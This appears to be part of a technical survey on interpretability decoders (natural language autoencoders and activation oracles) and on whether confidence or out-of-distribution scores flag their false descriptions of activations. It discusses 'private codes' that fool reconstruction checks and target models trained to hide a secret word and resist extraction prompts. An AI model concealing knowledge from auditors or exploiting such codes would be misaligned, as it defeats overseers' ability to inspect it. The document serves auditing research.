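Dingeto calls wording like "market" and "mirror" a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on. Suppose the verbalizer tends to write "market" when the activation has some property unrelated to markets. The reconstructor, which trains on the verbalizer's output, can learn to recover that property from the word. Both models then do well on the training objective, but a human reader gets a false statement. Denamganaï's swapped-vocabulary proof showed that reconstruction scores cannot rule this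 out. In the sandbox, private codes arose from ordinary training in all five runs, three with stories and two with the marketplace. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80.

One marketplace code was in a slot the target model had not yet read, so the word could not describe anything in the activation. "Paint" in the story above is a similar case.

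To check whether these were conventions between two particular models, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without the verbalizer's output. With this reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the second reconstructor was not just worse overall. The reconstruction score for whole descriptions fell by 0.17 to 0.38.

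A warning based on the error of the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer misses coded descriptions, because that reconstructor gives them a low error, so they count as confident confabulations. An independent reconstructor should be less likely to do this, but the experiments do not include an AUROC for its error. Codes could also defeat a warning based on agreement between samples, because a verbalizer that uses "market" as a signal will probably write it in every sample.

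### Absent from the activation or lost in the description

When the NLA makes a false claim about a story's ending, the activation does not contain the ending, which Dingeto calls a storage gap. When it makes a false claim about the shop in a marketplace, the activation often does contain the shop but the NLA fails to report it, which Dingeto calls a readout gap. Dingeto showed this with linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one fact from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. For some marketplace slots, probes recovered the value 55% to 72% of the time, but the NLA stated it correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

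The same warning may catch errors caused by missing information and miss those caused by a readout gap, or the reverse. A decoder with no information about the ending should spread its probability over the eight options, and a confidence score could detect that unless training has taught the decoder to favor one option anyway. With a readout gap, another tool can read the information from the activation, but the decoder may be confidently wrong about it. An out-of-distribution score isn't directly connected to either problem, because how unusual an activation is doesn't determine whether it contains a particular fact.

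Readout gaps also occur outside toy models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests oracles for Qwen3-8B models with a secret word. On one group of these models, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, even though a probe could still find the word inside them. By any distance measure, these activations should have been closer to the training data of the oracles that did worse.

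### A probe as a warning

A probe can serve as a warning by checking the decoder's claims one by one. In the stories, Dingeto flagged a claim whenever a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. All 27 flagged claims were false, but the decoder made 733 false claims about names, places and objects in total. The probe was not confident enough to judge 63% of all claims in these categories.

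Dingeto's remedy is to retrain the target model so that chosen facts stay easy to read. During training, small linear classifiers called heads try to predict those facts from the activation, and the target model learns to help them. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{heads}},$$

where $w$ sets how much the heads matter. Afterwards Dingeto discards the heads and trains new probes and a new NLA. In the run on 400 stories, the new NLA made no false claims about names, places or objects, and the private codes disappeared. It still got 706 of the 800 activities and endings wrong, because the activation still did not contain them. But flipping one of those false claims now had almost no effect on the reconstruction, so here the claim-flip test did work as a warning.

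Dingeto then tried the method on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with 64 common words as the chosen content. The NLA lists words as having occurred in the last 64 tokens, and a probe estimates whether each one did. With co-trained heads, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Without them it reached 0.82, so an auditor who can't retrain the target model may still get a useful warning from an ordinary probe. At one threshold, the probe on the retrained model flagged 93% of the false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct. The NLA made 252 claims in the main audit, of which about 140 were false. An auditor who trusted only the unflagged claims would accept about 102, of which around ten would be false.

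Unlike an OOD score, the probes test each claim separately, but someone has to choose the facts in advance and label examples to train them. The retraining helped only with the chosen words. For the next 64 most common words, a probe distinguished real words from randomly substituted ones with an AUROC of 0.66 on the retrained model and 0.70 on the ordinary one. The probe for the chosen words still performed well when an adversary edited descriptions to keep the reconstruction score high.

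For 64 words, the retraining raised Pythia's language-modeling loss by 0.010 nats (about 1% higher perplexity), with an uncertainty range that includes zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (15% to 22% higher perplexity). The benefit also shrank when training continued without the heads. After 250 such steps, the average AUROC of new probes for one group of chosen words had fallen from 0.98 to 0.83. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit.

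The largest model Dingeto tried this on was Pythia-160M, and many of the results come from a single training run. Large models may also fail for different reasons. When Dingeto audited a released NLA for a seven-billion-parameter model, the missing details were largely absent from the activation, so the problem was a storage gap rather than a private code. The toy experiments show that codes can form under the standard training recipe, but not how common they are in decoders for large models.

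### Adding a known concept

The stories offer no way to make activations gradually less familiar. Concept injection does. The experimenter records a target model's activations on text about a concept, such as oceans, and on other text, and takes the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is the concept vector $v$. The experimenter then adds it to the activations while the model processes unrelated text:

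$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here $m$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $\alpha$ is the injection strength. At $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is as long as a typical activation. The experimenter knows which concept the decoder should report and can set the size of the change.

Jack Lindsey introduced a test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) to see whether models can notice changes to their own activations. The target model reports on itself, without a separate decoder. None of the production models falsely claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey cautions that when a model did name the injected concept, many of the further details in its answer may have been confabulated.

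For decoders that discard length, strength matters only through direction. Suppose $h$ has length $m$ and is perpendicular to $v$. Adding $\alpha m v$ turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is $\alpha$, which is 27° at strength 0.5, 45° at strength 1 and 76° at strength 4. Doubling the strength again to 8 adds only 7°. Beyond that point the decoder receives nearly the same input whatever the strength. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the unscaled vector, however, keeps growing:

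$$d^2(h + \alpha m v) = d^2(h) + 2\alpha m\,(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} v + \alpha^2 m^2\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

An OOD score for such a decoder should therefore use vectors of length one here too.

The last term also explains why two concepts at the same strength can get very different scores, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ did in the earlier example with two correlated numbers. An experimenter can therefore test a warning by holding the strength fixed and checking whether concepts with higher scores produce more errors.

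Bazzani and Mossing (2026) applied concept injection to NLAs for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They started with 58 concepts but dropped xylophones because that vector did not make the model talk about xylophones. They injected each concept at layer 12 while the model processed 48 web documents, and a judge decided whether the NLA's description was noticeably about the concept. Their standard score uses injection strength 1, but they also measured how often descriptions mentioned the concept at other strengths. The standard NLA, trained only on layer 24, mentioned the concept more reliably when given activations from layers 12 or 18.

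They also tried to reduce false claims with a short final training phase, in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify from the document or its likely continuations and penalized false ones. Claims about the text became more accurate, but the NLA mentioned injected concepts less often. A likely reason is that the injected concept is in the activation but not in the document, so a judge that sees only the document would count a correct report of it as false.

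The injection strength $\alpha$ can differ from the size of the change that reaches the decoder, because the layers in between transform the injected vector. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) note that injections of equal strength relative to typical activation length may not disrupt a model equally at different points in its training. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and had the model pick out the altered sentence. At strength 4, the finished base model OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when they injected at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they injected six layers later. Experimenters should therefore compute the OOD score at the layer the decoder reads, and not use $\alpha$ as a substitute.

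Rubin and colleagues also found a readout gap. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%).

### False reports after an injection

Bazzani and Mossing's score measures how often a description mentions the right concept. A test of warnings also needs to measure how often it mentions a wrong one, since some decoders are biased toward certain words. In the secret-word tests of *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, for example, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of one model's activation differences when the secret was a different word.

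*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) comes closer to the test needed. Its decoder works from a short list of concepts that a trained encoder finds in the activation. The experimenters injected 58 concepts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed the message "Hi.", and a judge graded each answer as directly relevant, related or unrelated to the concept. The decoder had never trained on altered activations, yet it gave directly relevant answers much more often than a decoder without the encoder or Llama itself. But the test used only one injection strength, so it cannot measure how errors change as activations become less familiar.

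The largest collection of wrong answers comes from models reporting on themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at several layers and strengths. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words with no apparent connection to the injected concept.

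If decoders behave the same way, distrusting the word "apple" would catch three quarters of such errors without looking at the activation. An OOD score should have to beat that rule. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent responses, which become more common at high strengths, from their detection rates. It would be sensible to do the same in a test of warnings.

Injecting a concept can cause errors that reflect the concept itself or errors that come from disturbing the model's activations. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports both kinds in a model that describes photographs. Without an injection, no caption mentioned a chosen object that was absent from the photograph. Injecting that object's concept made 5% of captions mention it at strength 0.2 and 42% at strength 0.4, while injecting a random direction never did. When the experimenters instead asked the model whether the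 object was in the image, injecting the concept raised false "yes" answers from 7% to between 12% and 19%, but unrelated or random vectors caused similar changes.

These captions are false, but a decoder that reported the same object would be right about the activation. A test of warnings about decoder errors should therefore count a description as correct if it names the injected concept, wrong if it names an unrelated one, and a miss if it names neither.

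### Errors against injection strength

With such grades, an experimenter could plot the share of wrong answers at each strength next to the average OOD score. The shape of the error curve largely determines whether the score can work. Suppose a decoder gives 100 answers at each of three strengths, and the OOD score simply rises with strength:

| Injection strength | Wrong answers if errors rise steadily | Wrong answers if errors are lowest in the middle |
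|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 80 |
| Medium | 50 | 20 |
| Strong | 80 | 80 |
| **AUROC of the OOD score** | **0.77** | **0.50** |

In the last column, injection strength matters a great deal, but the score is useless for ranking answers because errors at weak injections get the safest scores.

The second pattern is plausible. At a weak injection the concept may be too faint for the decoder to detect, and at a strong one the activation may no longer resemble anything the decoder can interpret. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the text that models write after an injection. As strength increased, the share of outputs that expressed the concept rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted outputs kept rising. If decoder accuracy also rises and then falls, an OOD score might catch the errors at high strengths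 but would miss those at low ones. Counting omissions separately from false claims would help, since a description that leaves out a faint concept may contain nothing false.

A less familiar input sometimes improves the answers. In another test in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, the decoder had to recognize that the target model was about to comply with a disguised harmful request. Bypassing the encoder gave the decoder a kind of input it had never trained on, but its success rate more than tripled for one type of disguise.

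Random vectors are a useful control because they change the activation without adding a concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting concept vectors made a model an average of 21.1 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it had detected an injection, compared with 0.24 points for random vectors of the same length. The random vectors may well have the larger Mahalanobis distance, though. In the two-number example, adding a vector in a random direction to the mean gives, on average, five times the $d^2$ of adding an equally long vector along $(1, 1)$. If a decoder confabulates about random vectors, an OOD score should catch those errors easily, but that would show little about whether it catches errors on meaningful activations.

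No one appears to have published a curve of decoder errors against injection strength together with an OOD score. Bazzani and Mossing's experiment already has the decoders, the concepts and a range of strengths. It would also need grades for wrong concepts, descriptions of uninjected and randomly altered activations for comparison, and a distance computed from the same activations to serve as the OOD score. Even then, the changes would be artificial, and Rubin and colleagues note that their own injections differ from what happens in a model during normal use. Adding a vector at every token is a much simpler change than those fine-tuning makes throughout a network.

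## Models trained to hide a secret word

Torrielli and colleagues' secret-word test is the most direct published comparison of warnings with the correctness of decoded answers. All their warnings are confidence scores, so the results are only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution scores.

### How a model learns a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based the first of these models on Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. They sampled twenty words, each a single token, from 1,000 common English nouns. For each word, another language model wrote short conversations in which an assistant gives hints and a user asks for more or guesses wrongly, so the word never appears in the training data. A copy of Gemma 2 9B trained on these conversations has to infer the word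 from the hints it learns to imitate.

The copies never gave their secret words when asked directly, and adversarial prompts extracted the words in only 2.4% of attempts. A second language model that read the copies' hints guessed the right word 54.5% of the time, so the copies had clearly learned their words.

That last result is a problem for testing oracles, because an oracle that reads activations from the hints could reconstruct the hints and guess the word from them, without finding the secret itself. Torrielli and colleagues avoid this by taking activations from the last ten tokens of a user prompt such as "Hint me", before the target model has written anything.

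The small training sets are another concern, since they could leave an unusually strong trace in the activations and make the secret too easy to read. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore added ten times as much unrelated chat data for the later version they describe in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They also prompted each model to hint at any word, to check that it would choose its secret. Torrielli and colleagues trained forty more target models, twenty for each of two larger base models, with equal amounts of hint and chat data.

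The Gemma-2-9B oracle of Karvonen and colleagues named the secret word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. This leaves many wrong answers that a warning could flag.

### Five ways to measure confidence

The study covers four oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

The cheapest method uses the probability of the answer. The oracle writes its answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the confidence is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer word:

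$$c = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is 72%. This tends to be too low because it counts only one way of writing the answer. An oracle may give nearly all its probability to one word but divide it between "moon" and "Moon".

Agreement is the share of twenty samples that give the most common answer word. It helps with this because it counts different ways of writing the same word together. Agreement depends on the sampling temperature $T$, because the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become 69% and 31% at $T = 0.5$, and 55% and 45% at $T = 2$. A low temperature therefore produces more agreement whether the answer is right or wrong.

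The third method takes the number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is. The fourth uses the oracle's probabilities for the five labels from "very low" to "very high", rescaled to add up to one. Torrielli and colleagues tried three ways of turning these into a score. One assigns the labels values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and takes their probability-weighted average. The simplest, which appears in the table below, is the probability of "very high".

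The last method, forced choice, needs a list of possible answers. The software computes the probability $P(w)$ that the oracle would write each candidate word $w$, and divides by the total for the list:

$$c(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w')}$$

The word with the highest value is the answer, and that value is the confidence.

### Results

Each cell of the table gives accuracy, calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, in that order.

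| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 41% / 0.26 / 0.84 | 23% / 0.13 / 0.84 | 22% / 0.04 / 0.67 | 43% / 0.15 / 0.91 |
| Agreement, $T = 1$ | 40% / 0.06 / 0.83 | 23% / 0.15 / 0.85 | 22% / 0.18 / 0.72 | 43% / 0.13 / 0.89 |
| Written number | 41% / 0.58 / 0.52 | 23% / 0.75 / 0.40 | 22% / 0.78 / 0.50 | 43% / 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 41% / 0.43 / 0.81 | 23% / 0.07 / 0.78 | 22% / 0.18 / 0.64 | 43% / 0.09 / 0.81 |
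| Forced choice | 65% / 0.08 / 0.94 | 53% / 0.08 / 0.94 | 59% / 0.09 / 0.92 | 55% / 0.13 / 0.96 |

Forced choice has the best accuracy and AUROC on every oracle. Among the methods that work without a list, answer probability and agreement rank answers about equally well, but agreement takes twenty times as many generations.

The confidence number the oracle writes is useless. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer but was right only 21.7% of the time, so the number's calibration error is 1 − 0.217 = 0.783 and its AUROC is exactly at chance. On Qwen3.6-27B, the number was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. For example, the oracle gave one right and one wrong answer about a model hiding "blue", and wrote 100% confidence for both. Agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

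The probabilities the oracle assigns to the five labels recover some of the signal that its written number misses. "Very high" is the most likely label for almost every answer, right or wrong, but its probability varies. If it were 95% for one answer and 60% for another, the oracle would write "very high" for both. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the high written numbers to a general tendency of chat models to express high confidence whether or not they are right.

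The probability of the answer on Gemma-2-9B has the lowest calibration error in the table, 0.04, but its AUROC is only 0.67. This probability is low for most answers, which is consistent with the oracle being usually wrong.

Temperature affects calibration considerably. For Qwen3-8B, the calibration error of agreement fell from 0.33 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.06 at 1.0. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 0.61 to 0.18 over the same range, and to 0.04 at 1.75. The best temperature therefore differs between oracles. Torrielli and colleagues chose the temperature at which average agreement on a set of graded words matched the oracle's accuracy on them. With graded answers for only five secret words, this brought the calibration error on the other words close to the best achievable.

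### Why a list of candidates helps

In free-text answers, generic words compete with the secret word. Suppose the secret word is "moon" and an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 60%, "password" 20%, "moon" 12%, "snow" 3%, and the other eighteen candidate words 5% between them. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret", which is wrong. Forced choice includes only the candidate words, which total 20%, so "moon" gets 12/20 = 60% and the answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues identify this effect as surface form competition, a known problem in multiple-choice tests of language models.

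Their data support this explanation. They took the wrong free-text answers that named none of the twenty words and ran forced choice on the same activations. Forced choice found the secret word in 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the oracle, compared with 5% for guessing. Even when the word was missing from all twenty samples, forced choice found it in 23% to 30% of cases. Many of these errors are therefore readout gaps, in which the oracle had some information about the word but did not write it.

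*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment. An oracle had to report a model's answer using activations from text in which the model had already given it. The oracle succeeded in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 of 16 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" But random guessing between two options would get about 8 of 16 right on average, and 11 or more right about 10% of the time. The second question clearly produced more usable answers, but the experiment is too small to show that the oracle read more from the activations.

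Forced choice's higher accuracy matters as much to an auditor as its better ranking. If an auditor keeps only the most confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least 90% of those are right on every oracle. Free-text answers on Gemma-2-9B are right only 21.7% of the time, so even with a perfect confidence score, at most about 43% of the kept half would be right.

### Obvious errors and believable ones

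The free-text AUROCs are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the errors name none of the twenty words. Every correct answer is one of those words, so a rule that flags all other answers never flags a correct one. On Qwen3-8B, this rule flags 98% of the errors and scores the other 2% the same as correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99. That is higher than the AUROC of any confidence method in the table, and the rule doesn't use the oracle's probabilities.

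An auditor without the list can't use this rule, but could still dismiss many of the errors on sight. In the Qwen3-8B oracle's free text, only about 70 of roughly 3,500 errors named a wrong word from the list. Some other errors may have been believable, such as a related noun outside the list, but exact-match grading does not separate these from the rest.

Forced choice turns these obvious failures into definite guesses. On Qwen3-8B, it raises the number of correct answers from about 2,480 to 3,880 out of 6,000, but it also produces about 2,120 errors, all of them believable words. An auditor who ignored the confidence would see about thirty times as many specific wrong answers as before.

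The AUROC of forced choice, 0.92 to 0.96, is the strongest evidence in the study that a confidence score can detect confabulations. Right and wrong answers both come from the same list of ordinary nouns, so the score cannot succeed by spotting generic words or empty outputs.

When the free-text oracles copied a word from the target model's prompt, agreement and the probability of the answer were both usually lower than for correct answers. But a copied word like "password" is again easy to recognize. This would be harder in a long conversation, where a copied word might be a plausible secret.

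### Differences between secret words

An oracle's accuracy depends heavily on which word the target model is hiding. With agreement over twenty samples, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83% of the time about "moon" and 12% of the time about "rock". The Gemma-3-27B oracle was right about "rock" 59% of the time, so the same word can be hard for one oracle and easier for another. The Gemma-2-9B oracle failed on all 300 questions about "wave" and all 300 about "song".

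Because of these differences, a score could do well just by distinguishing the twenty target models from each other. Suppose a score has a single value for each target model and happens to rank the models exactly by the oracle's accuracy on them. No score with one value per model can do better. The accuracies that Torrielli and colleagues list for each word are enough to calculate its AUROC:

| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
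|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score with one value per target model | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, $T = 1$ | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Agreement's AUROC exceeds this ceiling on three of the oracles, so agreement must help separate right from wrong answers about the same word. On Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC of 0.72 is below the ceiling and could in principle come entirely from differences between the target models. Computing the AUROC separately for each word would show whether it does.

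The first row also indicates how well some OOD scores could do. Fine-tuning moves a model's activations, and it may move them further for some secrets than for others. A score that measured only this movement would have roughly one value per target model. Even if the oracle were always less accurate on models whose activations had moved further, the score could not do better than 0.74 on Qwen3-8B. To exceed that, it would have to distinguish between prompts given to the same model.

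The choice of layer is another reason for caution about OOD scores. Torrielli and colleagues tested every layer of the target models with 100 questions each. On all four models, the most accurate layer was one the oracle had never trained on. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% at layer 28 and 47% at the best layer the oracle had trained on. On the other three models, the gaps were between three and five percentage points. These differences are within the noise for 100 questions, so the unfamiliar layers were no worse but not clearly better. A warning that flagged them as unfamiliar would have flagged some of the most readable activations.

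### Changing the strength of the injection

Torrielli and colleagues also built three scores specifically for oracles. The one closest to a warning about the input varies the injection strength. The oracle answers at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the normal strength, and the confidence is the share of these answers that match the most common one. An oracle that reads an activation clearly should give the same answer at every strength. If the activation is perpendicular to the oracle's own vector, injecting it at these strengths turns that vector by 27° to 56°, compared with 45° at the normal strength.

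The other two scores use power sampling, which draws whole answers with probability proportional to $P^\alpha$, where $P$ is the oracle's probability for the answer. When $\alpha$ is above 1, this favors more likely answers. The sampler starts with one answer, repeatedly proposes a new ending, and accepts or rejects each proposal according to how probable it is. One score is the share of proposals accepted. The other is how often the final answers agree across ten runs of the sampler.

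| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer at different strengths | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Agreement of power samples, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Acceptance rate, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary agreement, $T = 1$ | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The acceptance rate is close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The oracle usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so the sampler accepts almost every proposal, right or wrong. Agreement between power samples is a much better signal, but it takes about five times as long to compute as ordinary agreement and doesn't consistently improve on it.

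Varying the injection strength gave a useful ranking on three oracles but not on Gemma-2-9B. With only five strengths, the confidence can take just five values, from 20% to 100%, so it is also poorly calibrated. A deeper problem may be that an answer can stay the same either because the activation is clear or because the oracle would write "secret" whatever the activation contained. In the second case, the answer gets the highest confidence even though the oracle isn't reading the activation.

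An activation could give stable or unstable answers whether its source is familiar or strange, so the weak results of this test are not evidence against distance-based scores.

### Keeping only repeated answers

Bauer and colleagues' filter requires eight of ten samples to agree, so it uses the same signal as the agreement score. It raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by removing nearly all the errors, but it also removed about 60% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the oracle gets about 466 right, and the filter keeps only about 183 of these, along with 11 wrong answers.

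Ten samples seem to be enough. On Qwen3-8B, Torrielli and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 using only the first ten of their twenty samples and 0.83 using all twenty. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.81 and the calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.24.

The 11 remaining errors are the confident confabulations. In each case, the oracle gave the same wrong answer at least eight times out of ten, so asking the same question more times would probably not reveal the error.

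The 94.3% also depends on how often the oracle was right before filtering. The filter kept about 39% of the right answers (183 of 466) and 2% of the wrong ones (11 of 534). If these rates stayed the same for a harder secret that the oracle names only 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the filter would keep 39 of the 100 right ones and about 19 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 68% of the kept answers would be right. An auditor who doesn't know the base accuracy therefore cannot assume that 94.3% of the kept answers are right.

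### Confident errors in retrained oracles

Confidence can also fail after a change to the oracle's own training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, which found that oracles trained on a model with the same secret became worse at naming it, also examined how certain they were. The measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v q(v)\,\log q(v),$$

where $q(v)$ is the probability of each possible token at the point where the oracle names the word. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. An entropy of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 45 tokens, and an entropy of 0.9 to choosing among about 2.5.

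If the retrained oracles had become unsure of the word, their entropy should have gone up. It did with target models that gave hints freely, where average entropy rose from 1.9 for the original oracle to 3.1 for the oracles trained on the same secret. But with target models that had also learned to refuse attempts to extract the word, average entropy fell from 3.8 to 0.9. It was about as low for oracles trained on a different secret, so entropy couldn't be used to tell which oracles had the blind spot.

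In one set of answers about a model hiding "leaf", the original oracle gave its top choice an average probability of 80% and gave "leaf" 63%. The oracle trained on the same secret was slightly more certain, giving its top choice 86%, but it gave "leaf" only 28%. The experiment shows that an oracle can lose accuracy without any consistent increase in entropy, even on activations that closely resemble its training data. It did not measure how well entropy predicted errors in individual answers, so it has no AUROC to compare with those of Torrielli and colleagues.

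### When the secret is unknown

A real auditor may not know whether a model has a secret. Every target model in the study by Torrielli and colleagues hides one of the twenty words, and the study has no comparison group of unmodified models. An unmodified model has no secret word, so any word the oracle produced would be a false alarm. Forced choice would always cause one, because it always picks a word from the list. Agreement might be low for such a model, but this has not been tested. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* compares secret-word models with their originals, but it uses NLAs instead of oracles.

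Forced choice also depends on the list containing the secret, which it did in every test. In the example with "moon" at 12%, removing "moon" from the list would leave "snow" with 3% out of a total of 8%, or a confidence of 38%. A word to which the oracle gave little probability would then look like a reasonable guess. It is still unknown how often a list without the secret would produce high confidence, which matters to anyone compiling a list of suspected secrets.

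Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement at a temperature of 1 when an auditor has neither a list nor graded examples. They say ranking matters more than calibration here, because the auditor would check the most confident answers by hand. That seems right for a single word, which is quick to check against the model's hints. A hidden objective would take much longer to verify, so each confident error would waste more of the auditor's time.

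All four oracles also follow the same training recipe, from Karvonen and colleagues, and an oracle trained differently might distribute its probability differently. The order of the methods is consistent across two model families, which is encouraging, but this is evidence about only one kind of oracle.

Cywiński and colleagues describe a one-token secret as a relatively simple form of hidden knowledge. Two samples agree if they contain the same word, but two paragraphs can agree on one claim and contradict each other on another. This problem arises with NLAs even for secret-word models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions state the secret at 14% to 27% of token positions. Each of these descriptions also makes other claims, which a warning would have to score separately.

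## Models taught invented facts or a hidden objective

Auditors are more likely to ask what a model has learned about someone, or what its objective is, than to look for a single hidden word. Researchers have built models for which the answers to both kinds of question are known, by teaching them biographies of invented people or objectives that explain dozens of separate habits. No study of these models appears to have tested whether out-of-distribution warnings predict errors in the decoded answers, but several collected much of the data needed to do so.

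### Invented people

Many early tests of decoders asked for common knowledge. For example, the target model's input might mention the United States, and the decoder had to name the country's currency. But a decoder is itself a language model and may already know the answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the input text and the question but no activations. It got 64% right, the same as a decoder trained to read the target's activations.

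Their own test, PersonaQA, asks about people who don't exist. Each person has a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then asked decoders about the activations. The test has three versions:

- **PersonaQA** gives people attributes that fit the stereotypes associated with their names.
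- **PersonaQA-Shuffled** mixes the attributes among the people, so a name no longer predicts them.
- **PersonaQA-Fantasy** uses invented names and invented attributes.

A decoder that reads what the target has learned should do about equally well on the first two, while one that recovers the name and guesses should do well only on the first. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes for models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

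| | PersonaQA | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained decoder | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Untrained decoder | 23% | 12% | 0% |

The trained decoder, a forerunner of the activation oracle, was trained only on questions about system prompts. Its accuracy on country of origin fell from 72% to 3% after the shuffle. When it was given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes more often than the shuffled ones.

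The grading partly explains the untrained decoder's 12%. This method produces one answer for each layer of the decoder, and the grader marks the set correct if any answer contains the right word. There are few common sports and board games, so many of these matches are probably luck.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they taught the decoder the Fantasy facts and gave it activations from a target that had never seen them. The decoder was right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% in a similar test where the target had learned the facts. With at most ten possible values for each attribute, some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But a grader who checks answers against the biographies would mark all of them correct, even though the activations could not have contained the facts.

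Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They gave the target model a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the activation oracle questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and about 14% for the full oracle. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Stereotypes should not help with shuffled data, so the oracles seem to have decoded some of the learned facts.

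The grader searches the oracle's answer for the right word and accepts a few synonyms, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey". It would reject a synonym missing from its list and accept an answer that named several sports, including the right one. The facts may also not be in the activations, which is a more serious problem. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of direct questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. A probe could help show whether a fact was present, but often only three to five people share an attribute, which is too few to train one.

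### A confident guess from a name

A guess based on a name is a hard case for any warning because the decoder can be both sure and wrong. Suppose a decoder reads the name $n$ clearly and gets some weaker evidence $e$ about what the target has learned. If the two are independent sources, its probability for an answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid n, e) \;\propto\; p(a \mid n)\; p(e \mid a).$$

Suppose the name Maria Silva alone makes Brazil 80% likely and Norway 2% likely. The target has learned that she is from Norway, and the evidence favors Norway over every other country by a factor of three. The weights are then 0.80 for Brazil, 0.06 for Norway and 0.18 for the rest. They sum to 1.04, so the decoder answers "Brazil" with a probability of 0.80/1.04, or 77%.

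The next question is about her favorite board game. Her name gives no hint, so ten games start at 10% each. Equally strong evidence favors mancala, so the decoder gives that correct answer with a probability of 0.30/1.20, or 25%. A confidence score would rate the wrong answer, "Brazil", as much safer than the right one, "mancala". Repeated sampling would also favor the wrong answer, because "Brazil" would come up about three times as often.

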